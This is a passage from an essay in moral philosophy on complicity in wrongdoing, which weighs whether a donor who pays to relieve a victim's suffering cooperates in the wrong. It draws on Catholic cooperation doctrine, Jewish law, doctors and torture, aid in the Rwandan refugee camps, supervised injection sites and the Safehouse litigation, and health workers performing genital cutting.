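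Catholic writers disagree about whether paying for an abortion is immediate or mediate cooperation. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's campaign essay *No Taxpayer Funds for Abortion!* classifies it as immediate, and paying taxes that fund abortions as remote. Oderberg reserves "immediate" for people who perform part of the act, so for him someone who pays for it is a mediate cooperator.

This may not make much difference to the verdict. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), where the Supreme Court cited the theologians, the owners of a business objected to buying health insurance that covered contraceptives they believed would destroy embryos. Oderberg classes the payments as material and mediate, and as dispensable because the government could have paid instead. But they were also proximate, because the owners would have been financing specific, identifiable behaviour rather than paying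 into a general fund. He concludes that, given how grave the owners thought the wrong was, they could not have justified paying, even to avoid fines that might have closed the business.

By the same reasoning, it counts in the donor's favour that her money pays for something specific that is not wrong. But an earmark isn't enough by itself, since the earlier donor's $5,000 gift to the prison was spent entirely on anaesthetic and still freed money for two more executions. Here is how Oderberg's questions apply to this donor, to the donor in the basic case and to the donor who pays the assassin.

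| | Anaesthetic in the basic case | $5,000 gift to the prison | Fee for a skilled assassin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which wrong does the money help? | None | The two extra executions | The killing |
| Where does the relief come from? | The drug | The drug | The way the assassin kills |
| How close is the help to the wrong? | Does not arise | Fairly remote: the prison must choose to spend its savings on executions | Proximate: it pays for this killing |
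| Could the wrong happen without it? | Yes | Perhaps not, if the prison has no other money | Yes, but with the clumsy assassin |
| Result | Nothing to justify | Needs a serious reason, and no less harmful way to relieve the pain | Impermissible |

Oderberg mentions anaesthetics only in passing. He writes that handing a surgeon an instrument is proximate cooperation compared with anaesthetising the patient, which is itself proximate compared with serving a meal before the operation. So he regards an anaesthetist as cooperating in surgery. But surgeons usually need their patients to lie still. If the killer in the basic case also needed the victim to lie still, the donor would be a fairly close cooperator.

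A helper must also consider scandal, which in this tradition means leading other people into wrong. *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?* (Watt, 2021) considers the messages that help can send. In one of its examples, a daughter should not pay her college fees with the proceeds of her father's crimes, partly because he would think she was prepared to overlook them. If he leaves her the money in his will, she may perhaps accept it, since he can no longer think this, but she should take care that other people don't. A donor who quietly pays a third person to give an anaesthetic sends the killer no message, but a charity that signs a public agreement with a prison might send one.

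### Disputes about the rules

Philosophers who reject double effect have little reason to accept Oderberg's first three conditions as he states them. Even people who accept the doctrine disagree about where formal cooperation begins. Thomistica's *The Dubious Guidance of the New Natural Law Theorists on "Formal Cooperation"* takes a narrow view, on which a helper who is certain that someone will misuse her help still cooperates only materially, unless she gives it for the sake of that misuse. Watt's definition of formal cooperation is wider and includes anyone who intends another person to make a wrongful choice, even one who hopes that the choice will come to nothing or will prevent something worse.

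According to the philosopher Dominic Farrell, Barrera instead objects that the rules cannot explain how people become complicit in harms that a whole market causes, when each of them contributes almost nothing. The case of the bandits and the beans raises the same problem. Oderberg would judge each small donor very remote and entirely dispensable, whatever their gifts did together.

Oderberg's advice to play safe in doubtful cases may be the weakest part of the scheme for donors. He even suggests that someone with equally good reasons for cooperating and for refusing should perhaps refuse. This makes sense for a person who stands to lose wages, because only she loses by refusing. But when the reason for helping is a victim's pain, refusing protects the donor's conscience and leaves the victim exposed to that pain. Archbishop Anthony Fisher, whom Watt quotes, sees something of this danger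 when he warns that avoiding all cooperation in evil would mean abandoning most human activity and could itself be "a sin of omission".

### Urging a lesser evil

The donor who pays for the skilled assassin seems to be encouraging a lesser evil in place of a greater one. Catholic writers disagree about whether this is ever permissible, even when the encouragement is only advice. None of them thinks that the wrongdoer himself may commit the lesser evil. But if a would-be murderer is determined to do something wrong, most people would readily say that his intended victim may beg him to steal a laptop instead, even though the theft would still be wrong and the victim would have suggested it.

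Pruss (2017), in *Counseling the lesser evil*, defends the victim by double effect. People usually stop considering an option once they prefer another. If the murderer comes to prefer theft to murder, he will normally stop considering murder, even if he hasn't yet decided to steal. Preferring the less bad option is good, so the victim can try to produce that preference as a means of staying alive, and foresee the theft without intending it. The plan works just as well if the murderer steals nothing. Pruss added that he was "not very confident of any of the above", though he published a fuller defence the following year, *Counseling Lesser and Proportionate Evils*.

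Watt objected in the comments on the post that plenty of good people agree theft is better than murder, and that merely agreeing will not divert a murderer. He has to start planning the theft, or at least be tempted by it, and she thinks it is wrong to want him to do either. In her 2021 article, she says that advising a criminal to shoot only at the legs is formal cooperation, however good the motive. In her view, a commander who has lost control of his soldiers may order them not to massacre their captives, but he may not suggest mutilating the captives instead. Pruss asked whether the commander could at least say that murder is even worse than mutilation. Watt replied that this depends on whether he intends the soldiers to plan the mutilation.

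Watt's view is hard to accept because she concedes that suggesting mutilation might be the best way to save the captives' lives. Pruss's account fits the laptop example better, and he limits it sensibly. He thinks such advice should rarely be public, because it may encourage people who were not set on doing wrong. A commenter asked whether his reasoning implies that Catholics ought to promote birth control to reduce abortions. Pruss answered that the argument doesn't cover anyone who intends the lesser evil itself.

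The donor in the basic case doesn't need Pruss's argument, because she recommends nothing wrong. She can also tell the killer not to hurt his victim, which Watt would allow. The donor who pays the skilled assassin does need the argument. Pruss thinks a victim may unlock his safe to make theft more attractive than murder. This donor could likewise say that she was making the skilled assassin more attractive than the clumsy one, and that she would be delighted if the killer hired neither. Oderberg's third condition still seems to exclude her payment. Two philosophers who both start from double effect could therefore disagree about the fee, though probably not about the anaesthetic.

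### Voting for a law that restricts a wrong

Legislators face a similar problem when they can limit a practice that they cannot end. Rodríguez Luño's *The Catholic Lawmaker and the Problem of a Seriously Unjust Law* discusses a case from section 73 of Pope John Paul II's *Evangelium Vitae* (1995). There are too few votes to ban abortion, but a legislator who believes it is gravely unjust could cast the deciding vote to replace a permissive law with a stricter one. John Paul II held that the legislator may support the stricter law to limit the harm, provided that his or her absolute personal opposition to abortion is well known.

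Finnis (1996), in *Unjust Laws in a Democratic Society*, explains how this can be consistent with an absolute rule. He believes it is always wrong to support making abortion legal. Suppose a bill reads "Abortion is lawful up to 16 weeks". In a country where abortion was illegal, a legislator who supports the bill supports permitting abortions. Where abortion was legal up to 24 weeks, a legislator who supports the same bill supports prohibiting abortions between 16 and 24 weeks. The two legislators are choosing different things, and only the first breaks Finnis's rule.

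He adds that even a vote in favour is not always support. If only those who voted for a proposal at one stage can ask for it to be reconsidered at the next, a legislator might have to vote for it to defeat it.

The same reasoning applies to a law requiring that prisoners receive an anaesthetic before execution. Such a law might be a step towards introducing executions in a country without the death penalty, but in a country that already executes prisoners in agony, it removes pain from killings that would happen anyway. The meaning of a donor's gift likewise depends on what was happening before she gave it.

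Other Catholics think Finnis permits too much. According to the Australian site Super Flumina, section 73 does not cover a vote for permissive legislation merely because the vote would limit harm. Colin Harte, who debated the question with Finnis, held that voting for a restrictive law can itself be unjust to the people the law leaves unprotected. Watt places herself between Finnis and Harte.

In *Cooperation and Immoral Laws* (Watt 2012), Watt draws her own line between banning some wrongs and regulating how people commit them. She imagines the head of a men's prison where sex is common and includes many rapes. In her view, he may announce that he will punish rape severely while tolerating the rest, but he may not issue consent forms for prisoners to complete before sex, because he would be inviting them to prepare for sex outside marriage, which she believes is wrong. Readers who don't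 share her views on sex can still apply the distinction to executions. A legislator could vote to forbid the execution of any conscious prisoner but, on Watt's view, could not vote for a manual telling staff how to sedate a prisoner and then kill him.

The two laws may have much the same effect in practice, because officials who want to keep executing people will respond to the ban by writing a manual. Watt can say that the legislator only foresees this. A stronger point in favour of the ban, at least for someone who opposes executions, is that officials can also comply with it by stopping them.

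### The two sides of the river

Jewish law gives less weight to the helper's intentions and more to the effect of the help. Weiner (2020), in *Conscientious Objection*, explains that rabbis read the biblical command not to put a stumbling block before the blind as a ban on giving people the means to sin. In the Talmud's example, someone hands a cup of wine to a Nazirite, who has vowed not to drink it. Handing it over breaks the command only if the two are on opposite sides of a river, so that the Nazirite could not have reached the wine alone.

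The rabbis of the Talmud still prohibited help on the same side of the river, but under a separate, less strict rule against assisting sin. Because that rule is rabbinic rather than biblical, later authorities have found many exceptions to it. Some allow help that comes before the moment of the sin, or help to a person who then helps the sinner. Nobody has to give up a livelihood to avoid assisting with something that will happen anyway. Many authorities also drop the rule when the sinner knows exactly what he is doing and has made up his mind, especially if the help may keep him from something worse. Weiner concludes that a doctor may write prescriptions, refer patients or provide anaesthesia for procedures the doctor considers wrong, provided the patients could get the procedures anyway and the doctor does not perform them. Not all contemporary rabbis agree.

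The river test resembles Oderberg's question about dispensability. For Oderberg, a helper whom the wrongdoer could easily replace can justify helping with a weaker reason, whereas the Talmud uses the river test to determine whether the more serious prohibition applies at all.

In the basic case, the killer can plainly act without the donor's help, and he has no use for the anaesthetic she supplies. Suppose instead that a court has forbidden a prison to execute anyone without an anaesthetic, and the prison cannot obtain any. A donor who supplies the same drug from the same motive now makes the execution possible, and without her the prisoner would have lived.

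The test is less helpful when many people are willing to hand over the cup. Each of them can say that the Nazirite would have got his wine from somebody else, just as Franz could say that Hans would have done the torturing. The rule against assisting forbids them all from helping, but the exception for sinners who have made up their minds would permit it again. That exception is reasonable for Weiner's patients, who choose what happens to their own bodies, but it would be a strange excuse for helping a murderer, because his determination to kill is what makes him dangerous.

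### The tortured patient

Oderberg treats a helper who meets his conditions as having done nothing wrong. Lepora and Millum (2011) argue in *The Tortured Patient* that complicity in torture always counts against an act, but that a doctor sometimes ought to be complicit anyway.

They measure complicity by how much a person is likely to assist the wrong and how far she shares the wrongdoer's intentions. Either can be enough to make her complicit. A doctor who agrees to attend a waterboarding session is complicit even if she never touches the prisoner, because her presence looks like an endorsement. Lepora's later book with Goodin is stricter, since it requires at least a potential contribution to the wrong.

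Suppose interrogators have beaten a prisoner so badly that he may die. A doctor could probably save him, but if he recovers, they will torture him again. Lepora and Millum ask her to consider three things:

1. The consequences. A promotion for the doctor counts for nothing, while a credible threat to her life might excuse her. Benefits to the prisoner count, and so do effects on other people. If every doctor refused to work with torturers, governments might torture less. But one doctor rarely has any evidence that her own refusal would help, and without it she should not neglect the patient in front of her.
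2. The prisoner's wishes. Only he can decide whether it is better to live and face more torture or to run a greater risk of dying. If he is unconscious, she should treat him and ask when he wakes.
3. How complicit she would be. If she treats him because he asked her to, and would have refused the torturers had he wanted something else, her complicity is slight. A colleague who treats him because the prison pays her to follow orders is more complicit, since following those orders means helping the torturers on purpose.

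A doctor who decides to help must also keep her complicity as small as she can. Suppose the torturers want her to certify that the prisoner is fit, and the prisoner, who has a weak heart, wants to stay alive. She may warn them about his heart, but she should not tell them anything else they could use, such as his fears. She can also secretly collect evidence for a future investigation.

Critics of medical involvement can cite The Hastings Center, which says that a doctor's presence makes torture worse for the victim because it suggests that even medicine has sided with the torturers. The doctor may not notice this effect. It applies more to a doctor who stands and watches than to one the prisoner has asked for treatment, but a prisoner in the next cell may not know why the doctor is there.

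Lepora and Millum would keep the absolute bans in professional codes, because the bans condemn torture and give unwilling doctors a rule to cite, but would enforce them case by case. This combination is slightly awkward, since a government that learns of the exceptions can tell a reluctant doctor that she qualifies for one. But enforcement is already rare. By their count, only 35 doctors had been held to account for involvement in torture since the Nuremberg trials, although doctors had a part in at least 40 per cent of reported cases.

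They disagree with Oderberg's rules most sharply over amputation as a punishment. They argue that if a state is going to cut off a prisoner's limb, it is better for him that a surgeon does it under anaesthetic than that an untrained official does it in the public square without any. The surgeon may count this in favour of operating. By Oderberg's rules she must refuse, because she would be carrying out the punishment herself, but the anaesthetist, who performs no part of the amputation, might be justified. That distinction seems too strict if the prisoner is begging for the surgeon. It is also easier to defend a donor who pays the surgeon than one who pays the skilled assassin, because the surgeon's skill benefits a patient who will live with the result and can ask for her help.

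### The Rwandan camps

Aid agencies faced the problem on a much larger scale in 1994. Between April and July, extremists in Rwanda organised the murder of between 800,000 and a million Tutsi. When a rebel army took power, many of those responsible fled to Zaire and Tanzania, along with hundreds of thousands of other Rwandans. *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (Binet, 2026) describes how the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ended up working in camps under the killers' control. The killers threatened refugees who wanted to go home, diverted large amounts of aid and used the camps as bases from which to reconquer Rwanda.

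The way the agencies distributed aid made this easier. They had laid out the camps by Rwanda's administrative divisions, which left many of the old officials in charge. Binet reports that these officials drew up the ration lists, greatly exaggerated the number of people on them and kept much of the food. In one Tanzanian camp, the UN refugee agency employed some of them as assistants at $24 a month.

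In November 1994 the charities in Zaire unsuccessfully asked the UN Security Council for a police force to separate the killers from the other refugees. MSF's French section then left Zaire, and it left Tanzania in December, because it refused to keep strengthening the killers with material aid or making them look legitimate. The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed because the refugees still needed help and the sections thought there was more to try. The Belgians worked to reduce the leaders' control over aid, and the Dutch documented conditions in the camps to lobby governments. Little improved, and in July 1995 the Belgian and Dutch sections decided to end their programmes, and did so by the end of the year.

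None of the sections shared the killers' aims, so in Catholic terms they were all material cooperators. They disagreed about whether the good their aid did was enough to justify the harm. That balance had also shifted since the summer. MSF's chronology (2025) records that in July MSF Holland announced 10,000 cases of cholera and 800 deaths around the Zairean town of Goma. The Moscow Times' *Charity Quits Camps* reported that by the time the French section withdrew from Tanzania, its coordinator there put malnutrition at 2 to 4 per cent among the refugees and about 7 per cent among Tanzanians. Aid was by then doing less good than at the height of the epidemic, while the killers were still profiting from it, so help that was justified in July could have become wrong by December without anyone's intentions changing.

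The French section's departure was also easier to justify because the others stayed. Its patients still had some prospect of care, but the killers probably lost little for the same reason. If every agency had left together, the killers would have lost far more, and so would the refugees. The sections that stayed had a reasonable case for doing so as long as they had a realistic plan for weakening the killers' control. Staying became harder to defend as the months passed and the plans failed.

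The agencies in the camps could rarely be sure that their food would not also feed a commander's militia. The donor in the basic case avoids this problem by providing an anaesthetic, which helps the victim without supplying the killer.

### Integrity, regret and dirty hands

Some people would refuse to treat the tortured prisoner even if they accepted that treating him would do the most good. Bernard Williams's George, who opposes chemical weapons, has a similar reason for turning down the laboratory job. Williams thought that people's deepest commitments make them who they are, and that it is unreasonable and an attack on their integrity to expect them to set these aside whenever doing so would do more good.

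Lepora and Millum reply that a doctor cannot appeal to integrity merely by saying that she hates torture, since they are addressing doctors who hate it. She has to explain why complicity would violate her values more than abandoning a patient would. Another doctor who is just as appalled might feel that her integrity requires her to treat the patient. Stronger reasons can outweigh even a good appeal to integrity, and Williams himself accepted something like this. He thought Jim should probably shoot one prisoner to save the other nineteen, though he did not think the answer was obvious.

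A donor's appeal to integrity is weaker than George's. He would have to spend his working life on weapons research, while she only has to buy an anaesthetic. If she can't bear to be involved in the killing and someone else is willing to pay, it seems fair to leave it to them. If nobody else will, the victim suffers an hour of agony so that she can keep her integrity.

In "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973), Michael Walzer imagines a politician who must decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows where his group has hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the city. Walzer thinks the politician may be right to give the order, but will be guilty of a moral wrong if he does. He thinks a good politician will know this and feel guilty, and he would not trust one who felt nothing.

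Many philosophers find Walzer's view contradictory, because an act cannot be both right and wrong all things considered. But the view makes sense if the rebel still has a complaint even when other people's lives outweigh it. Similarly, someone who breaks a promise in order to take a stranger to hospital acts rightly but still owes the promisee an explanation and perhaps some compensation. So it is useful to ask whether anyone has a complaint against a justified helper.

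In the basic case, the victim has no complaint against the donor. The donor may grieve for him, and it would be strange if she didn't, but she has nothing to feel guilty about. Williams described a special regret that people feel about harm they caused without fault, such as that of a lorry driver who runs over a child he could not have avoided. The donor's position differs from the driver's because she had no part in the death.

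The donor to the prison may be in that position, or a worse one. Even if she had a good enough reason for her gift, the two extra prisoners have a complaint against her, and she owes them more than regret. At the least, she should object to their executions, admit what her gift made possible and arrange her next gift differently. The tortured prisoner who asked for treatment has no complaint against his doctor, but later prisoners may have one if her work helps the torturers to carry on. That gives the doctor a good reason to collect evidence in secret.

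Opposing the practice is therefore partly a way for a helper to repair what she has done. It also shows others that she rejects the practice, which may be why John Paul II wanted the legislator's opposition to abortion to be well known. In July 1994, MSF Holland told its teams to keep working in the camps while pressing publicly for the perpetrators to face justice. A doctor who denounces the prison may never see her patients again, so she may have to wait until it is safe to speak out. The donor in the basic case has nothing to repair, but she has the same reason as any other bystander to oppose the killing, and she still has that reason after buying the anaesthetic.

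## Whether paying condones or prolongs the practice

A donor who openly opposes a killing but pays for the anaesthetic can still face two complaints. The first is that she condones the killing, because her gift treats it as acceptable. The second is that she entrenches the practice, because her gift makes it last longer or spread further. The first complaint depends on what the gift means, while the second is a prediction that evidence could support or refute.

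A donor can condone a practice or prolong it without doing both. Suppose she pays in secret, and prison guards who used to resign after hearing the screams now stay in their jobs. Nobody has taken her payment as approval, but she has helped the prison keep killing. A columnist who praises the prison condones the killings even if nobody reads the column and it does nothing to prolong them.

People treat the two complaints as one because condoning a practice can entrench it. If someone respected seems to accept the practice, others may accept it too. But this is a prediction, and a critic who makes it needs evidence.

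### Complicity in an injection

The philosophers Timothy Kirschenheiter and John Corvino consider whether people who run supervised injection sites and needle exchanges are complicit in drug use, supposing for the sake of argument that drug use is wrong. They take Mellema's three routes to complicity one at a time. Krieger sets out their argument as follows:

1. Enabling means contributing a key ingredient of a harm. Someone who sells a murderer his gun does this, but someone who sells him a baseball cap does not. Kirschenheiter and Corvino think a clean needle or a safe room is more like the cap, because the harms of injecting would come about without it.
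2. On facilitating, they cite studies in which needle exchanges and injection sites did not increase the prevalence of drug use.
3. On condoning, they argue that staff need not endorse drug use even by implication, because they can run a site while taking no view on whether it is wrong.

Kirschenheiter and Corvino concede that this covers only complicity in harm. Someone might think taking heroin is wrong for another reason, such as that it degrades the user. Fewer overdoses would not answer that critic, but the critic would still have to show that the staff take part in the wrong.

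The concession matters for donors because many people think an execution wrongs the prisoner however little it hurts. Even if a donor proves that she reduced the harm, she may still have taken part in the wrong. In the basic case she can prove separately that she didn't, because the killer has no use for what she bought.

Krieger rejects the first two steps. Someone who sells a murderer a gun is complicit even if the murderer could have used a kitchen knife, so it cannot matter to a needle supplier's complicity that the drug user could have found another needle. Supplying a key ingredient also normally makes the particular harm it is used for more likely, even if drug use falls across the city.

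He is right that the needle contributes far more to an injection than a cap does to a shooting. His second point depends on which harm he means. A booth and a needle may well make someone more likely to inject there, but with a nurse watching, they also make that person less likely to die. If harm is what counts, as Kirschenheiter and Corvino assume, the site has made the worst harm less likely.

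The donor passes even Krieger's stricter test in the basic case, because the anaesthetic is not part of what kills the victim. A donor who buys a machine that knocks the victim out and kills him in a single step would not pass.

Public Health Post's *Moralism, Public Health, and Supervised Injection Facilities* argues that first responders who give naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, cannot be condoning anything, because they were not there when the overdose happened and have no time for moral judgements. This defence does not cover injection sites or the donor, who pays in advance and knows what will happen. But absence is a poor test of condoning. A paramedic who parks outside a party because she expects overdoses does not approve of them, and someone who congratulates a murderer from abroad approves of the murder despite being absent.

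### Catholic critics and defenders

In 1999 the Sisters of Charity planned to open an injection site at a hospital in Sydney. The Vatican's doctrinal office warned that this would be "extremely proximate material cooperation in the grave evil of drug abuse", and they gave up the plan. Bernard Prusak, who tells the story in a 2019 essay for Commonweal, adds that a branch of Catholic Charities in Albany, New York, has run a needle exchange since 2010. Catholics who accept the same rules on cooperation have therefore reached opposite conclusions.

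Edward Peters, a canon lawyer, called the Albany programme formal cooperation, arguing that anyone who supplies needles to people who inject drugs intends them to inject. Scott Lefor disagrees in a 2019 commentary for the National Catholic Bioethics Center. He argues that staff at injection sites regard the drug use as practically inevitable and try to remove some of its effects, without wanting it or using it to achieve something else.

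Lefor condemns the sites anyway. Injecting requires equipment, so he thinks supplying it is essential to the act and therefore immediate material cooperation. The American bishops forbid Catholic hospitals to cooperate in this way in intrinsically immoral acts. Lefor says it makes no difference that the user could have found a needle elsewhere, or how many lives the site saves.

Counting the supply of something essential as "immediate" cooperation makes the term too broad. Oderberg reserves the word for people who carry out part of the wrong, and Lefor accepts that staff at the Vancouver site perform no part of the injection. If supplying something essential were enough, a city that knowingly supplied the water people use to dissolve their heroin would also be an immediate cooperator.

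Prusak defends the sites by appealing to intention. He imagines an Uber driver who discovers that his passenger is fleeing a crime but keeps driving because the passenger threatens to kill him. The driver helps the criminal escape, but he intends only to save his own life. Similarly, the people who run an injection site make drug use easier, but they intend to prevent infections and deaths and to encourage treatment. Prusak accepts that their cooperation is proximate, and doubts that it matters whether it is immediate, given how much danger the users are in. He would not give needles to people who were only starting to experiment with drugs, because that would encourage them.

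The limit is sensible, but it makes Prusak's defence depend on the users being set on injecting. He thinks addiction has taken away much of their power to stop. A prison governor or a slaughterhouse manager has no such difficulty stopping, so a donor to either cannot use this part of the argument. She has to rely on the benefit to the victim and on evidence that her gift will not encourage more killing.

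### Safehouse and whose purpose counts

American courts have considered a related question about Safehouse, a nonprofit that wants to open an injection site in Philadelphia. Visitors would bring their own drugs, and staff would give them clean needles and treat overdoses. In 2019 the Department of Justice asked a federal court to declare the plan illegal.

The government relied on a 1986 federal law against crack houses. Under it, anyone who controls a place commits a crime by knowingly and intentionally making it available "for the purpose of" illegal drug use. The law does not specify whose purpose this has to be. The trial judge decided that it had to be Safehouse's, and that Safehouse's purpose was to provide medical care and save lives.

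The Third Circuit Court of Appeals overturned his decision by two votes to one in *United States of America v. Safehouse* (2021). Judge Bibas, writing for the majority, held that the visitors' purpose mattered, not Safehouse's, and that Safehouse would break the law by deliberately opening its doors to people it knew were coming to take drugs. He called its motives admirable but said they made no difference, just as a child who steals bread for a hungry sister still commits theft.

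Bibas added that Safehouse would lose even if its own purpose counted, because people can have several purposes and one of Safehouse's purposes was for visitors to take drugs there. Safehouse expected them to be more willing to accept treatment after taking drugs, when they were no longer in withdrawal.

That expectation is a problem for anyone who defends the site by double effect. If the staff want visitors to inject so that the visitors will listen to a counsellor, the drug use is a means to the good result, and Lefor was too quick to clear the staff of formal cooperation. The staff could reply that they need the withdrawal to end and would be just as pleased if something other than the drug ended it. That reply is convincing only if they would offer visitors another way to end it.

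Judge Roth, who dissented, knew of no other federal law that made innocent conduct a crime solely because of an unnamed third party's purpose. She imagined parents who let their addicted son take drugs at home so they can rescue him if he overdoses. The majority said the parents would not be breaking the law because the drug use would be incidental to his living there. Roth asked what would happen if he lived elsewhere and they invited him over only to take drugs under supervision. The government had conceded that Safehouse could legally offer the same service in a van parked outside its building.

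The majority's reading of the law resembles Lepora and Goodin's view that knowingly contributing is enough for complicity, while the trial judge's reading gives purpose more weight. But the judges were deciding only what Congress had forbidden, so it would be unfair to cite them as having decided that a nurse at the site would share the moral blame for drug use.

Since 2021 the parties have argued about religion. Safehouse claims that its board members' belief in the value of human life obliges them to offer the service. The trial judge dismissed the claim in 2024 because Safehouse was not a religious organisation. The appeal court reversed that ruling in July 2025. Porter (2025), in *United States of America v. Safehouse*, explained that the law on religious freedom also protects non-religious organisations, but expressed no view on the merits of Safehouse's claim.

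In the latest ruling, in April 2026, a federal judge rejected Safehouse's attempt to add its president as a claimant (D'Annunzio, 2026, *Philly Injection Site Row Judge Rejects Nonprofit's 'Ploy'*). The government then asked the court to dismiss the whole claim. Safehouse (2026) answered in July that it would move quickly to open a site once federal law allowed it. In its *Reply Memorandum of Law in Further Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed on 3 September, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that Safehouse can preserve life in many lawful ways and that Safehouse's belief is about public health, not religion. The judge had not ruled on the motion by then.

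### Whether help increases drug use

Kirschenheiter and Corvino's second step depends on evidence that injection sites do not increase drug use. Stable prevalence is not enough to show this, because prevalence is the share of people who use drugs and would not change if the same people injected more often or for more years. Cities also tend to open sites where drug problems are already bad, which makes it hard to tell what would have happened without the sites.

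Prusak interviewed Jesse Harvey, who was handing out clean needles from his car in Maine. Harvey said research showed needle exchanges did not increase drug use, but it was hard to keep this in mind "when you're handing someone a needle". He had been troubled by a radio story about a man who wondered whether the free supplies made it easier for him to take drugs. The man's worry is compatible with the research, since a programme could make it harder for him to stop but easier for someone else who meets a counsellor there.

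There is better evidence about prescribing heroin itself to people with severe addictions. Krieger cites a review of the randomised trials completed by 2012, which compared supervised heroin treatment with methadone or morphine. Heroin did better at keeping patients in treatment, reducing their use of street drugs, improving their health and reducing crime. Random assignment makes the trials good evidence of the treatment's effects on those patients. But the typical patient had already tried the alternatives without success, and trials of this kind cannot measure whether the programme makes heroin seem more acceptable to people outside it.

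On that second question, there is some evidence from Switzerland. According to Vital City's *Reduce Harm, Save Lives*, an essay in favour of such programmes, the number of new heroin users there fell by 80 per cent between 1991 and 2005, while the country was introducing heroin prescription, and the overdose rate halved. Such a large fall is hard to reconcile with the view that prescription led many young people to start. But prescription may not have caused the fall, since other things changed over those 14 years, and the Swiss figures are weak evidence about injection sites, which supply no heroin.

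King objects that harm reduction programmes count harms selectively, including overdoses and infections but not the further years of addiction or what families go through in those years. He asks whether preventing a death outweighs the harm of continued drug use. King is right that a full account should include those years. But if drug use lasts longer only because the users are still alive, most of them and their families would surely call that a success. It would be different if the programme led people to keep using drugs when they would otherwise have stopped.

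The donor in the basic case cannot entrench the practice through the victim's survival, because the victim dies. The comparable worry is that the killer and the public might change their behaviour because the death looks less terrible.

### Genital cutting by health workers

The risk of entrenchment seems greater with female genital mutilation, the cutting or removal of parts of a girl's genitals for non-medical reasons. Doucet, Pallitto and Groleau (2017), in *Understanding the motivations of health-care providers in performing female genital mutilation*, put the number of women and girls living with it at 200 million, in at least 30 countries. Traditional cutters did most of the cutting, usually with an unsterilised blade or razor, but doctors, nurses and midwives were doing a rapidly growing share in many places.

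Campaigns against the practice may have contributed to this by warning families about bleeding and infection. Some families responded by looking for a nurse instead of leaving their daughters uncut. Doucet and colleagues add that health workers are respected, so when they do the cutting they can make it seem safe and acceptable, which may promote it further.

Their review covered 14 studies from 2001 to 2016, in African countries where cutting was common and in Western countries with migrants from such places. The studies sampled between 11 and 468 health workers each. Some health workers believed a girl would suffer less harm if they cut her than if a traditional cutter did. Others mentioned their culture, the fee or community pressure. Those who refused were worried about the girls' health or the law, or thought the practice was bad.

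The review gives health workers' reasons for cutting, but surveys of motives cannot show whether their involvement kept the practice going. Researchers would need to compare similar communities where health workers did and did not take up cutting, and follow the rates of cutting over many years. People also tend to give flattering reasons for what they do, so a midwife who earns a fee may sincerely say that she is protecting the girl.

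The World Health Organization condemns cutting by anyone, including health workers. Doucet and colleagues explain that cutting violates a girl's rights and the medical duty to do no harm, and that sterile instruments do not make it safe. Removing healthy tissue can still cause harm years later. Because so much of the harm remains under better conditions, even a small increase in the number of girls cut could cancel the benefit, by the same break-even reasoning as for extra killings.

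These health workers do the cutting themselves, so they are principals. A donor is more like someone who pays for an anaesthetic that a third person gives to a girl before a traditional cutter arrives. The payer spares the girl pain and takes no part in the cutting. But if parents in the village had hesitated only because of the pain, the gift might lead them to go ahead.

A donor should find out why people object to a practice. If they object mainly to the part of the harm she would remove, she may also remove their objection. This is less likely if they object to the killing or cutting itself.

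### Whether partial reforms delay abolition

Opponents of the death penalty face the same uncertainty. In a 2024 column for Verdict, the law professor Michael Dorf imagines every American state that executes people switching to a single large dose of a barbiturate, a sedative that some places use for assisted dying. Each execution would be less likely to involve torture. But a ready supply of the drug could let states carry out executions faster, and fewer botched executions might make the public more willing to keep the death penalty. Dorf writes that "no one really knows" how these effects balance.

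In *Beating Hearts* (2016), Sherry Colb and Michael Dorf considered whether improving conditions for farmed animals prolongs animal farming. Larger cages might be a step towards ending it, or they might make people more comfortable about eating animals and so increase demand. Colb and Dorf surveyed several historical reform movements and concluded that it is almost impossible to predict whether a partial improvement will lead to further change or weaken the movement for it.

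Joseph-Ignace Guillotin, the French doctor who proposed execution by a beheading machine in 1789, illustrates the difficulty. Popular histories often credit him with hoping that a quick and equal death would be a step towards abolishing the death penalty. France used the guillotine until 1977 and abolished the death penalty in 1981. These dates don't show that the machine delayed abolition, because we don't know how long France would have gone on executing people by older methods.

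An experiment could test part of the claim about animals. Researchers could show some people news of a welfare reform, show others unrelated news, and then compare how much meat each group buys and how strongly it supports further reform. This would show whether the news makes people complacent in the following weeks. It would be much weaker evidence of the effect over 20 years, because in that time campaigners also decide what to ask for next and companies decide whether to fight them.

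Whether a reform hastens or delays abolition matters even when we don't know which it will do. Suppose a practice kills the same number of victims each year and would end in 20 years without the programme. The break-even fraction for extra killings then also applies to extra years. In the earlier example, the anaesthetic removed 4 of the 5 units of pain in each killing. If each death counts for 10 units of harm, the programme does more good than harm if it delays abolition by less than about seven years. If each death counts for 100, the limit is about nine and a half months.

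Suppose a donor expects the programme either to delay abolition by five years or to bring it forward by five. If both are equally likely, they cancel out on average, and she should pay because of the pain relief. If she judges by total harm and each death counts for 10 units, she should pay even if she is sure of the delay. If each death counts for 100, she should refuse if she thinks the chance of delay is above about 58 per cent.

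If someone regards death as by far the worst part of an execution, fairly modest evidence that the programme entrenches executions therefore gives them a reason to refuse to fund it. The mere possibility that it will delay abolition isn't enough, because it might also hasten abolition. Supporters who defend the programme as a step towards abolition need evidence too. They would do better to defend it by the pain it relieves, which is much easier to predict.

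These calculations are for a whole programme. The single payment in the basic case is very unlikely to affect how long the practice lasts, particularly if nobody hears about it. A donor who funds a national programme, or whose gift other donors will copy, has more reason to worry about prolonging the practice.

Whether a donation prolongs the practice also depends on what it funds. Dorf suggests that many lethal injections include a paralysing drug to keep witnesses from seeing the prisoner shake. The drug may also hide a failure of the sedative. It could therefore make executions more acceptable to the public without relieving any pain. A donor worried about prolonging the practice should refuse to fund it, and could ask for monitoring that would reveal whether the prisoner was awake.

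### Whether open opposition cancels condoning

A donor can answer the charge of condoning more directly by saying that the practice is wrong. *Evangelium Vitae* contains similar advice for legislators who vote for a partial restriction on abortion. A Canadian court took much the same position on drugs when it ruled in favour of supervised injection. *Canada's highest court unchains injection drug users* quotes the court's reasoning that society must not approve of addiction but has to manage it where it exists.

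This seems right about condoning. Observers have little reason to think a donor accepts a killing if she has told them she doesn't and acts accordingly. But her statement has to reach the people who might misunderstand the gift. A private letter to the governor won't help if the prison then names her in a press release about its humane executions.

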